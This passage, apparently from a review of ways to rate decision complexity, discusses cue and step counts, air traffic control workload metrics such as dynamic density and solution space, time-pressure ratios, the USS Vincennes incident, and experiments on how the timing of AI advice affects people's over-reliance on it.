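Everyone in the study did the tasks in the same order, from easiest to hardest, because the later tasks relied on familiarity with the earlier ones. Practice could therefore have made the crew task look easier than it was, or fatigue could have made it look harder. The numbers of cues and links also rose together, so the results cannot show which caused the trouble, or whether a link should count twice as much as a cue.

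Some of the 36-point fall in accuracy may reflect disagreement with the researchers' own formula for ranking answers. Only one day has the highest consumption, but managers could reasonably disagree about where to send a maintenance crew, and the researchers acknowledge that other solutions may have been sensible.

### Where the counts go wrong

Salimzadeh and colleagues count each case in an experiment as at least one separate step. A session in which people answered 210 questions about quality control in a drinking-glass factory therefore scored 420 for coordinative complexity, 140 times the score of the reoffending example, even though a worker can inspect one glass without remembering the last. Long sessions do cause mental fatigue, as the researchers point out, but fatigue is a matter of workload rather than complexity. Dividing by the number of cases gives a much more plausible two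 steps per question. An assessor should always score one decision and separately record how many decisions a person must make.

The count excludes stakes, because the researchers found no way to translate them into cues or steps. They also assume that a table, a photograph and an intricate plot take the same number of steps to read. Missing information lowers the score when it should raise it. If the sensor for the cooling tank fails, the supervisor has eleven indications instead of twelve and one changing value instead of two, so her decision looks simpler even though she has lost the reading she needs most.

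The labels "low", "medium" and "high" are also less informative than they look. Component complexity is low for a task with fewer than five cues, medium for five to nine, and high for more than nine. These cut-offs come from George Miller's research on short-term memory, which found that an average person can hold between five and nine objects. But a defendant's profile stays on the screen, so the reader need not hold it all in memory, and an experienced reader may take in several items as one familiar pattern. The reoffending example has eight cues and counts as medium. Adding a counterfactual explanation, which is meant to make the task easier, brings the total to ten and changes the label to high. The cut-offs for steps and changes come from the quartiles of the study's own sample, so "high" on those measures means only high for a laboratory experiment.

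Beckmann and Goode make the more basic objection that totals include things a person never has to think about at the same time. They tested this with data from 294 students, who had to bring the outputs of a simulated system to target values by adjusting its inputs. One version had three inputs, three outputs and six relationships between them, and another had twice as many of each. The students' performance on the two versions did not differ significantly after adjusting for how much they knew about the system, although the larger system was twice as complex by any simple count.

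The measure that fitted best was the largest number of inputs affecting any single output, since a person has to consider those together. The fit was imperfect. Students controlled one version slightly better than the original, although that version had more of these dependencies and should have been harder. The result also comes from only one kind of artificial control task. Still, after counting, an assessor can usefully ask how much the person must consider at once. The supervisor can read the ten steady indications one by one, but she may have to interpret the tank level, the line pressure and the state of the pump together. An assessor might judge the demand on her better from those three than from all twelve.

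A count also assumes that people perform the acts on the list. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* describes a shopper who tosses a coin between two similarly rated pairs of headphones instead of reading the comparison. In the experiment, 29 of the 64 managers who used the chatbot did something similar when they pasted in some or all of the wording of at least one task. They finished about 59 seconds faster on average, with no significant difference in accuracy or workload. The managers chose whether to paste, so the time saved may have had other causes. But a person who hands the question to the chatbot no longer performs all the acts the assessor counted, so the score describes the task more accurately than it describes the person's share of it.

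### The case for counting anyway

Salimzadeh and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their rules as a first step, say that future versions should cover stakes and the form of the display, and have published their scores so that others can check them. They argue that researchers had no common scale and often chose tasks because a dataset was available or an earlier study had used the same one. Even a rough scale lets a reader see that two experiments on reoffending differ by more than a hundred cues. Salimzadeh and colleagues make their strongest claims for the scale among simple tasks, where the factors it omits vary least.

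*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* adds that a count made in advance lets researchers separate the task's demands from the interface's. Terms like "simple" and "complex" are also too coarse to compare studies. The three tasks in the experiment support this argument for the order of the scores, but they don't show that a task scoring 31 is ten times as hard as one scoring 3.

Counting is therefore most defensible for ranking similar decisions, such as two emergencies in the same plant or two layouts of the same panel. The assessor should report the three numbers separately unless there is evidence for how to weight them, and should note what the count leaves out. For the leak, the record would list 13 cues, three steps and two changing values. It would also note that the stakes are high, that she must read three of the indications together, and that a failed sensor would lower the count but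 make the decision harder.

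## Rating a changing situation in air traffic control

The record for the leak shows that two values change but has only one rating for the whole ten minutes. If a second alarm sounds in the sixth minute, the supervisor's decision gets harder but the rating stays the same. Wood's dynamic complexity has the same limitation when an assessor scores it once, in advance. Air traffic researchers have developed ratings that a computer can recalculate every few minutes from radar data.

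An en route controller keeps aircraft safely apart within a sector, a block of airspace they cross on their way between airports. According to *Survey of Methods to Predict Controller Workload for Real-Time Monitoring* (Roychoudhury, Spirkovska and colleagues, 2018), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged a controller's workload only by the number of aircraft it expected in the sector in any one minute. Traffic managers reroute or delay flights when the forecast exceeds the sector's limit. But the count is the same whether fourteen aircraft fly parallel routes or routes that cross.

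### The dynamic density equation

Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, a NASA report, proposed adding what the aircraft are doing to how many there are:

DD = W₁TC₁ + W₂TC₂ + … + W₈TC₈ + TD + CI

DD is dynamic density, each TC is a traffic complexity factor with its own weight W, TD is the number of aircraft in the sector, and CI is the controller's intent. The researchers interviewed three working controllers and two former ones, and kept only factors that a computer could calculate from radar data as the traffic moved. Each of the eight factors counts aircraft over a two-minute interval:

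- aircraft that changed heading by more than 15 degrees
- aircraft that changed speed by more than 10 knots (or 0.02 Mach)
- aircraft that changed altitude by more than 750 feet
- aircraft whose nearest neighbour is within 5 nautical miles
- aircraft whose nearest neighbour is 5 to 10 nautical miles away
- aircraft in a predicted conflict with another that is now within 25 nautical miles
- aircraft in a predicted conflict with another that is now 25 to 40 nautical miles away
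- aircraft in a predicted conflict with another that is now 40 to 70 nautical miles away

In the simplest version, every weight is 1. Suppose a sector contains ten well-spaced aircraft. Six of them change heading, speed or altitude, and the software predicts that one will come into conflict with an aircraft that has not yet entered the sector. The score is 10 + 6 + 1 = 17. If both aircraft in the predicted conflict were among the ten, each would count and the score would be 18. Fourteen well-spaced aircraft in steady flight score only 14, although they would rank as the harder traffic on a simple count.

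Laudeman and colleagues left out the last term, the controller's intent. A controller might tell a pilot to climb because the pilot asked to or because another aircraft is in the way, and the second case takes more thought. Radar shows the same climb in both cases. The researchers judged that validating values for intent would be difficult in an experiment and virtually impossible in a working control centre, so they decided to test how well the equation worked without it.

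### Validation in Denver

They tested it for 24.5 hours in four high-altitude sectors at the Denver control centre. Observers sat behind the controllers and used laptops to log radio exchanges and actions at the radar screen, such as zooming or displaying an aircraft's route. The measure of workload was the number of events in each two-minute interval.

The number of aircraft alone explained 33% of the variance in activity on average. Dynamic density, which adds the eight factors, explained 55% with all weights set to 1. It had the higher correlation with activity in 17 of the 18 observation periods. In one of those periods, the number of aircraft had a correlation of only 0.16 with activity, while dynamic density had a correlation of 0.67.

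Part of this agreement may be circular. When a controller tells a pilot to turn, the observer logs a radio exchange and the radar then shows a change of heading, so one instruction can raise both the score and the activity that the score is supposed to predict. To that extent, the score measures work the controller has already done. The outcome also leaves out unobserved mental effort, since a controller who studies two converging aircraft for a minute and decides to leave them alone may produce no events.

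The researchers then used half of their 729 intervals to fit weights by regression and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they asked 65 controllers in Oakland how much work each factor caused.

| Term | Weight fitted to activity | Mean weight from controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | 0.79 | 1.00 (fixed) |
| Heading change | 2.17 | 2.40 |
| Speed change | dropped | 2.45 |
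| Altitude change | 0.88 | 2.94 |
| Neighbour within 5 miles | 1.02 | 2.45 |
| Neighbour at 5–10 miles | 1.18 | 1.83 |
| Predicted conflict, within 25 miles | dropped | 4.00 |
| Predicted conflict, 25–40 miles | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| Predicted conflict, 40–70 miles | 1.85 | 2.11 |

The fitted weights can change which traffic looks harder. In the example, if all six changes are in heading and the other aircraft in the conflict is 30 miles away, the ten aircraft score 22.8 and the fourteen steady ones score 11.1. If all six changes are in speed, the ten aircraft score 9.8, which is lower than the score for the fourteen. Laudeman and colleagues caution that speed may matter more in low sectors, where arriving aircraft slow down before landing.

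The fitted weights had a correlation of 0.71 with activity on the half of the data kept for testing, compared with 0.67 for unit weights and 0.65 for the controllers' own weights. Fitting therefore raised the explained variance modestly compared with unit weights, from about 45% to 50%. Some of the remaining variance probably came from bad weather, when almost every pilot asked how rough the ride would be. Those conversations took up the controller's time but did not show up on the radar.

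The fitted weights differ most from the controllers' own weights for predicted conflicts between aircraft less than 25 miles apart. The controllers gave these conflicts the highest weight, while the regression found almost no effect. Laudeman and colleagues suggest that such conflicts were too rare for the regression to detect an effect, because aircraft under radar control seldom get that close while still converging. A fitted weight indicates how much a factor helps to predict ordinary activity, so a rare event can get a weight near zero and still be the hardest thing a controller has to handle. Keeping such a factor is safer if the rating is meant to warn of overload.

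### Ratings by controllers

The FAA and NASA later tested dynamic density against controllers' ratings of the traffic. In their largest study, between 1999 and 2002, controllers and supervisors watched replays from 36 sectors and gave more than 6,400 ratings. A formula that combined measures from several organisations worked best overall, but it did poorly for the airspace around Cleveland, where it explained 32% of the variance in ratings. The number of aircraft explained 13%.

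*Airspace Complexity Measurement* (Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues, 2009) reports a smaller and more realistic study, again in Cleveland. Six controllers handled simulated traffic in three sectors and rated its complexity from 1 to 7 every five minutes, giving 693 ratings. The researchers started with 52 variables and kept 17. The new formula explained 69% of the variance in the ratings, while the number of aircraft explained 46%.

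The count alone had improved almost as much as the formula since the earlier study. This suggests that much of the gain came from better traffic data and from having people control the aircraft instead of watching a replay. Kopardekar and colleagues also tested the formula on the same ratings used to fit it, so 69% is probably too high for new traffic.

Some of the fitted weights are hard to interpret. The weight for aircraft within five nautical miles of each other is negative, which taken alone would mean that crowding makes traffic easier. But some other terms that measure how close the aircraft are have positive weights, so no single weight shows what causes complexity. The formula's errors also grew as the controllers' ratings rose, which the researchers think is because the data contained few high ratings. This is a more practical problem, because the formula is least accurate for the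 heavy traffic that a warning system most needs to detect.

### Forecasting the rating

Traffic managers need time to reroute flights, so a rating of the current situation comes too late for them. Roychoudhury and colleagues describe a study by Sridhar and others that predicted dynamic density 5 and 20 minutes ahead. The 5-minute predictions were accurate. The 20-minute predictions were less accurate, partly because they left out aircraft that had not yet taken off, but they still correlated well with controllers' activity.

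In *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management*, Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke of MITRE, a US research organisation, examined forecasts up to 120 minutes ahead for 41 measures taken from four earlier formulas. For each measure, they found the lead time at which the correlation between the forecast and actual values fell below 0.3. They also checked how well the measure predicted the ratings from the 1999–2002 study, whether it duplicated another measure, and whether it made operational sense (for example, adding an aircraft should never lower the score).

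Masalonis and colleagues kept twelve measures, including the number of aircraft, the volume of the sector and the number of pairs flying close together. Eight of the twelve came from a formula by the company Wyndemere. Some of these use the highest value over an interval instead of the value at one instant, which makes them easier to forecast. If a cluster of aircraft arrives four minutes late, a forecast of the value at one instant counts as wrong, even though a traffic manager would still have found the warning useful. They don't give a lead time for each measure, so an assessor should not assume that all twelve work two hours ahead.

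They also doubted that one combined number was the best display for a traffic manager. If a sector is three aircraft over its limit, the manager can remove three flights, but a high dynamic density score does not indicate what to change. The researchers showed eight traffic managers a chart with a separate bar for each source of workload. Some preferred a single number because they were used to one or feared too much information. Others thought the bars would help them judge whether a sector that had triggered an alert needed action. The managers liked a display that let them switch between the two.

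### Measuring the room for manoeuvre

Abdul Rahman, Borst and colleagues (2015), in *Sector Complexity Measures*, describe a measure that needs no weights. It scores how much of a controller's room for manoeuvre the surrounding traffic blocks. The calculation starts with every combination of speed and heading that one aircraft can fly, drawn as an area on a diagram. Each nearby aircraft rules out the combinations that would eventually bring the two closer than the required separation, which was five nautical miles in their experiment. The aircraft's score is the percentage of the area that is ruled out, and the sector's score is the average over all n aircraft:

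A_mean = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / n

The "solution space" measure describes what the controller can still do, on the assumption that fewer safe options make the task harder. If three aircraft have 20%, 30% and 70% of their choices blocked, the sector scores the average, 40%. An assessor may also want to record the highest value, because the average does not show that one aircraft has far less room than the others. Unlike dynamic density, the measure does not depend on how many aircraft have just turned or climbed.

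The experiment's eight participants had taken an introductory course in air traffic control but were not working controllers. They guided simulated aircraft through two sectors by changing only speed and heading, because all the aircraft flew at one altitude. The simulation ran at four times normal speed, and each participant rated their workload from 0 to 100 every minute. Sector 1 was smaller and had three crossing points, while Sector 2 had two crossing points with more space between them. Participants found Sector 2 easier even though it carried more aircraft on average, so aircraft count alone would have ranked the sectors' difficulty incorrectly.

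### Moving a rating to another sector

Weights from one sector are useful in another only if the same features cause the same amount of work there. Abdul Rahman, Borst and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Cross-sector transferability of metrics for air traffic controller workload*, apparently in the same experiment. They fitted weights in each sector and applied them to the other, using the 1998 equation and a 16-variable NASA formula from 2001, both without their altitude terms. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the participants' workload ratings.

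| Measure | Sector 1 | Sector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution space | 0.337 | 0.290 |
| Average number of aircraft | 0.297 | 0.276 |
| 1998 equation, unit weights | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| 1998 equation, weights from the same sector | 0.190 | 0.296 |
| 1998 equation, weights from the other sector | 0.317 | 0.245 |
| 2001 formula, unit weights | 0.170 | −0.015 |
| 2001 formula, weights from the same sector | 0.375 | 0.266 |
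| 2001 formula, weights from the other sector | 0.230 | 0.231 |

These are rank correlations of a type that tends to give low values, so they are not comparable with the Denver figures. In three of the four transfers, the correlation fell when the weights came from the other sector. The exception was the 1998 equation in Sector 1, which did better with borrowed weights than with its own. The researchers suspect that outliers distorted the original fit. The solution-space measure outperformed every formula with borrowed weights, but the average number of aircraft did too in three of the four cases. The solution-space measure was only slightly better than that average, especially in Sector 2.

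Abdul Rahman and colleagues conclude that the solution-space measure is more reliable across sectors. They helped develop the measure, and they acknowledge that their regressions may have fitted chance patterns because they had many variables and few participants. In the MITRE study, by contrast, Masalonis and colleagues found that tuning a model to each of four US control centres improved its predictions only slightly. However, their general model already used data from all four centres, so they did not test it on airspace outside that data. The two studies do not establish how much accuracy a well-fitted formula loses in a new sector.

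A nuclear or chemical plant could use the form of the dynamic density equation but not its weights. Every two minutes, a computer might add the number of indications the supervisor needs, the number that have moved by more than a set amount, and the number it predicts will cross an alarm limit within 20 minutes. For the leak, this could give 12 + 2 + 1 = 15, and a second alarm would raise the score at once. The plant would have to set the thresholds from its own records and use equal weights until it had enough data to justify others.

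### Automation and machine learning

Researchers have also used these ratings to judge automation. Wei and others, cited by Roychoudhury and colleagues, compared ordinary control with an arrangement in which software kept streams of traffic apart and controllers handled merging and spacing within each stream. With the software, an adapted dynamic density score was 18% lower using experts' weights and 24% lower using fitted weights. The score describes traffic, so it may not capture the work of checking the software. Roychoudhury and colleagues also discuss future systems in which aircraft keep themselves apart and a controller steps in only when something goes wrong. Someone would need to predict whether the controller could handle the traffic at that moment.

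Recent research uses machine learning to find which aircraft create work for the controller. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on about three months of traffic in London Middle Sector, where most aircraft are climbing or descending. The network treats each aircraft as a point and links any two whose altitude ranges overlap. It uses a snapshot of the traffic to predict how many instructions the controller will give in the next ten minutes.

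The researchers then remove one aircraft from the snapshot and run the prediction again. If the network predicts twelve instructions with the aircraft present and eight without it, that aircraft accounts for four. This partly answers the complaint that a combined score gives a manager nothing to act on. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the number of instructions is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a skilled controller may resolve a difficult situation with one well-chosen instruction. They intend the network for research and training, not live operations.

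Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026), in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, count the pairs of aircraft that a controller must watch or separate. They started with a filter that other researchers had built for a sector near Brussels, but it did not transfer well to London. After feedback from two licensed controllers, they changed its distance limits, improved its predictions of climbs and descents, and excluded pairs of aircraft that were following one another without closing the gap. On 50 new traffic samples, the revised filter had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the original. The F1 score falls when a filter misses relevant pairs or flags irrelevant ones.

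To forecast the number of relevant pairs, they estimate the chance that each aircraft will be on each part of its route at a given time. For each two places, they multiply the two aircraft's chances by the share of past pairs there that were relevant, meaning that they needed attention. For example, if one aircraft has a 50% chance of being on one stretch, another has a 40% chance of being on a second, and 30% of past pairs there were relevant, they add 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the expected total. Forecasts made 45 minutes ahead had a correlation of 0.68 with the number of relevant pairs, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of the number of aircraft.

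That test covered ten hours of one day in one sector, and the "actual" number of pairs came from the researchers' own filter. The test therefore shows that their method forecasts their measure better than an aircraft count does, but not yet that the measure tracks how hard controllers find the traffic. Both London studies also rate demands on a human controller, so neither shows which traffic an AI system would find hard.

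## Rating time pressure and the number of options

A count of cues doesn't measure time pressure. The leak involves twelve indications whether the supervisor has ten minutes or three. The count is also a poor measure of how options affect complexity. Each additional option adds cues, although people ignore most of a long list, and a decision with no workable option may add none. Time pressure and options therefore need separate ratings.

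### Time needed and time available

The rating for time is a ratio:

time ratio = time needed ÷ time available

A person has time to spare if the ratio of time needed to time available is below 1, and can't finish without skipping something if it is above 1. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three models of time pressure that all use these two quantities.

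Suppose the supervisor takes 30 seconds to read each of the twelve indications and one minute to choose a procedure. She needs seven of her ten minutes, so the ratio is 0.7. The plant then installs an AI system that recommends a procedure after she has made her choice. She spends one minute reading the recommendation and its reasons, two minutes re-reading the four indications it cites, and one minute deciding whether to change her mind. She now needs eleven minutes for the same emergency, so the ratio is 1.1 and she does not have time for all the steps.

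The plant could lower the ratio by showing the recommendation first. If she reads it, checks the four indications and decides, she needs four minutes and the ratio is 0.4. But most of the time saved comes from leaving the other eight indications unread. Before comparing two ratios, an assessor should list the checks included in the time needed for each.

The time available runs from the moment she can start work to the last moment when acting still helps. If she waits two minutes for the AI system's recommendation before doing anything, she has eight minutes left. If the system will start a shutdown by itself in four minutes and she wants to read everything before allowing it, she needs seven minutes and has four, so the ratio of time needed to time available is 1.75.

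Supervisors also work at different speeds. One who takes 45 seconds per indication needs ten minutes without AI advice, so her ratio is 1.0, compared with 0.7 for her colleague. An assessor can report both a typical case and a slow one. Nuclear analysts go further and estimate the probability of running out of time.

Some of the time needed for a decision depends on the display. Klein describes the self-defence controls planned for JSTARS, a US surveillance aircraft. Operators had to decide very quickly whether a threat was serious enough to abandon the mission, but they had to reach the controls through menus that were usually two to five levels deep and in one case 19. A flatter menu would have lowered the ratio of time needed to time available, even if the threat stayed the same.

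### Felt time pressure

The ratio measures an actual shortage of time, while felt time pressure is the decision-maker's own sense of urgency. Either can occur without the other. A ten-minute limit on a two-minute task creates little pressure. A seller who claims there is "only one left" can make a buyer hurry when there is no real deadline. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026), a review of how time affects teams of people and AI agents, points out that people may also feel stress before a deadline because they expect it.

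An experiment with 42 people suggests that the difference between stress and time pressure matters. The researchers used a mock interview to create the stress people feel before a job interview. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* reports that this stress had little or no effect on the quality of decisions until the researchers combined it with time pressure. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of stress alone.

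An assessor can calculate the time ratio from recorded times and ask the person to rate their sense of urgency right after the decision. Comparing the two can help the assessor choose a remedy. A supervisor who felt desperate for time at a ratio of 0.5 may need practice or a less startling alarm, while one who felt calm at a ratio of 1.2 may need a clock on the panel.

### Simpler strategies

When time is short, people change how they decide as well as how fast. A compensatory strategy weighs every attribute of an option, so a strength on one can make up for a weakness on another, while a noncompensatory strategy does not allow this. For example, the supervisor could score each of her three procedures on safety, lost output and damage to equipment, which takes nine judgements, or compare them on safety alone and choose the safest, which takes three.

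Payne, Bettman and Johnson studied this choice in 1988 with computer simulations of decision rules and experiments in which people chose between gambles. As Klein summarises their result, people under time pressure did better by switching to simple noncompensatory strategies than by persisting with analytical ones. A thorough strategy is of little use if the person has to stop halfway through it. A rating based on all nine judgements may therefore overstate the supervisor's work when time is short, and it will not show that she has ignored lost output and damage.

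Gambles don't change while people think about them, so the result may not transfer fully to running a plant or fighting a battle. Rehak, Taylor and colleagues (2010) reviewed research on how people combine cues for the Canadian military in *Cue Integration in Dynamic Decision Making*. They found little on situations that keep changing and had to infer much of their account from studies of simpler decisions.

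Stress can also make people look at fewer cues and stick to their first assessment of a situation. But Klein argues that this can be sensible, because concentrating on the most important cues may work better than trying to use them all. Neerincx and colleagues think the effect of time pressure depends on expertise, since experts develop shortcuts that work.

Inexperience may be a larger problem than time pressure. Klein reviewed about 450 decisions that firefighters, airline pilots and intensive care nurses had recalled from difficult incidents. They admitted to 25 wrong choices, and Klein attributes 21 of these to a lack of experience. People may not recognise or admit all their mistakes, so the true number is probably higher. Still, an assessor who finds a high time ratio should check how experienced the decision-makers are before concluding that time is the main difficulty.

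### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the aircraft took off from an airport that both military and commercial flights used. The crew received an unconfirmed report that it was an F-14 fighter. They sent warnings on military and commercial radio frequencies and got no answer. Several crew members then announced that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and the commander ordered the attack. The ship's data files later showed that the aircraft had been climbing throughout.

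The US Navy's official inquiry, the Fogarty report, identified stress as a contributing factor and also criticised the ship's displays. Several behavioral scientists told a congressional committee that the crew had seen what they expected to see. Klein finds the displays a more convincing explanation. Altitude appeared as a four-digit number on a side screen, among similar numbers for speed, heading and other data, and no screen showed whether it was rising or falling. By some estimates, a crew member had to watch the number for five to ten seconds to see a trend, while listening to radio traffic in both ears. The system also changed the aircraft's identifying number during the incident. Crew members who entered the old number may have been reading the altitude of a different aircraft that really was descending.

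Klein doubts that more time would have changed the decision. The aircraft had left an airport that also had fighters during a battle, ignored the warnings and strayed from the centre of the air corridor, and an attack seemed to explain all of this. A commander with another five minutes and the same information might have reached the same conclusion. Klein thinks even a correct altitude reading might not have saved the airliner, because it kept approaching and did not respond.

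This is one researcher's interpretation, and the Navy's inquiry gave more weight to stress. But it shows a limit of the time ratio. The ratio can be below 1, meaning that people have time to read what is in front of them, even when the display leaves out the information they most need. An assessor should record missing or misleading information separately.

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which looked for better displays, decision aids and training. Klein, whose company also worked on displays for this class of cruiser, presents a redesign with separate screens for the trends in altitude and range. Operators would be able to see each trend at a glance instead of watching and remembering numbers for several seconds, and would be less likely to confuse a falling range with a falling altitude.

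### AI advice before or after a first answer

Time pressure may also change how people use AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best medicine 0.5 and a wrong one 0. One group saw the AI's recommendation and explanation from the start. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third got a random mix of advice from the start, advice after a first answer and no advice, and a fourth had no AI. By design, the AI scored 0.70 on average.

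The researchers created time pressure with two clocks on the screen, one for the session and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. Participants could take longer than 60 seconds without penalty, and those who saw no clocks had sessions of the same length. The experiments therefore changed how much time pressure participants felt more than how much time they had.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Over-reliance on advice that was shown first was 0.51 without clocks and 0.56 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Once people had worked against the clocks, they kept up the faster pace after the clocks disappeared. The order of the tests can therefore hide the effect of time pressure when the same operators work both with and without it.

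The second experiment therefore kept 316 people under one condition each for 20 minutes:

| Arrangement | Accuracy without → with clocks | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Answer first, then advice | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

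Over-reliance here is the share of cases in which a person gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was not the best one. When the advice came first, the clocks raised over-reliance from 0.41 to 0.59, this time a significant increase. Half of the AI's imperfect recommendations were correct but second-best, so accepting them was a smaller error than accepting a wrong medicine, which may help explain why accuracy barely fell.

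Whether giving advice first is better depends on the work. With advice first, a person spends 41 seconds per alien, treats about 29 in 20 minutes and earns roughly 22 points. With the other arrangement, they spend 55 seconds per alien, treat about 22 and earn 17. Advice first is therefore better for a long queue of minor decisions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, also cites the result as a reason to consider advice first when time is short. But the supervisor has only one leak to deal with, so she gains nothing from getting through a queue faster and has more to lose from accepting bad advice.

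Swaroop and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the puzzles. Easy and hard puzzles had a similar number and length of lines, so counting visible cues would have given them about the same rating, but the hard ones took more working out. The researchers compared people in the mixed group who worked under time pressure, divided by how much they over-relied on advice. On hard puzzles, the heavy over-reliers scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to their accuracy, and seeing the advice first was quicker. People who over-relied less did well with advice first even on hard puzzles. These comparisons were exploratory and each involved only a couple of dozen people, so they justify testing different arrangements for hard and easy decisions, but not yet adopting them.

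Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited two periods that a single deadline combines: the time people had to study a problem before giving a first answer, and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion afterwards. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects were present. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. People were less likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had less time to weigh it.

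This seems to contradict the alien experiment, but the order of events may explain the difference. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people start from the first answer they see and stop adjusting it sooner when rushed, so they stay close to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. The explanation is incomplete, since over-reliance in the alien experiment also rose slightly when people answered first. They had up to 60 seconds for the first answer and 20 to reconsider it, and the experiment did not test the two periods separately.

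Evidence from experts also fits this explanation. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do so again two weeks later with the AI's estimate in view. In each session, the experts judged half of the images against a timer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), apparently a further analysis of the same experiment, measures how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting it. The average was 0.48 without the timer and 0.54 with it. These averages combine good and bad advice, so the increase shows more reliance on the AI but not necessarily more over-reliance. The experts also tended to favour advice that confirmed their own earlier mistakes, but time pressure seemed to weaken this tendency, whereas Rosbach and colleagues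 had expected it to do the opposite.

*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools, and tests it by giving 20 people one hour for a programming task and 20 others four hours. The test is based on the assumption that people rely more on AI when they have less time, so the measure should be higher for the one-hour group. Cao and colleagues' result suggests that this assumption is too simple, at least for advice that arrives after a first answer. An assessor should therefore calculate separate time ratios for forming a view and for checking the AI's view, and note which comes first.

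### Time for judgment in military decisions

AI could give military commanders more time to think by collecting and sorting information for them, or less time if their forces use the speed to act sooner. Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, analysed 388 academic, military and institutional sources. They conclude that AI support speeds up the cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and that people move from working out a decision to approving options generated by a machine.

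The time ratio shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose an AI system cuts the time a commander needs from eight minutes to four by preparing a short list of options. If she still has ten minutes, the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.4. But if her headquarters now expects an answer in four minutes, the ratio rises to 1.0, and she has no time left to ask what the system omitted.

Galetta and colleagues do not establish how often this happens, because they categorised what documents say about AI and did not time any decisions. They also acknowledge that secrecy hides much of how armed forces use these systems. Their finding is still a good reason to record deadlines before and after an AI system is introduced, since an assessor cannot tell from the system's speed who gets the time it saves.

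*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave people either 15 or 4 seconds to respond to scenarios, some of them morally challenging, with and without AI assistance. If someone needed 6 seconds to read a recommendation and check one fact behind it, the ratio of time needed to time available would be 0.4 with the 15-second limit and 1.5 with the 4-second limit, so with 4 seconds they could accept or refuse the recommendation but not verify it.

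Neerincx and colleagues argue that human control depends on when people decide and how long they have, as well as on who has the authority. They recommend planning in advance the points at which a person can intervene, and letting automation handle routine work so that people can attend to urgent matters. They based this advice on existing research and two expert workshops, and did not test it. The advice depends on someone correctly identifying which matters are routine. The crew of the Vincennes, who mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter, might have found that difficult.

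### Many options

The best-known formula for the effect of options on speed is Hick's law. William Hick published it in 1952 after experiments in which people pressed the key that matched a light. For n equally likely options, the average response time is:

response time = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the task. The logarithm is 2 with three options, 3 with seven and 4 with fifteen. Going from three options to seven therefore adds as much time as going from seven to fifteen, and each further option adds less time than the one before.

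The law describes fast responses in which every signal has one correct key. A designer could use it to estimate how long the supervisor takes to find the right button once she knows what she wants. It does not cover the minutes she spends working out which procedure to use, and long deliberation may follow a quite different curve.

In a 1976 study of slower choices, John Payne asked people to choose an apartment from sets of different sizes. People tended to compare two apartments fully, but when there were six or twelve, they first eliminated some based on a few features and then looked more closely at the rest.

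Screening can greatly reduce how much information a person reads. Twelve apartments with eight features each give 96 pieces of information. Someone who rejects nine of them on rent alone reads 12 rents, then the seven other features of the remaining three, for 33 pieces in total. Counting all 96 would overstate the reading almost threefold. However, screening this way may reject an apartment that costs slightly too much but is better in every other way.

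More options can also discourage people from choosing at all. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that about 3% of shoppers who stopped at a display of 24 jams bought some, compared with 30% at a display of six. This became the standard example of choice overload. But in 2010 Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman argued in 2015 that the average hides real effects, which appear when the options are hard to compare or when people don't know what they want. Both reviews may be right, in which case the number of options is a poor measure on its own, and an assessor also needs to know how the options compare.

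### Few workable options

A decision can also be hard because few options will work, as in the pilots' example of a closed destination and a foggy alternate. Counting the options would make this decision look easy, because there are only two airports. The solution-space measure from air traffic control rates such decisions better, because its score rises as safe choices disappear.

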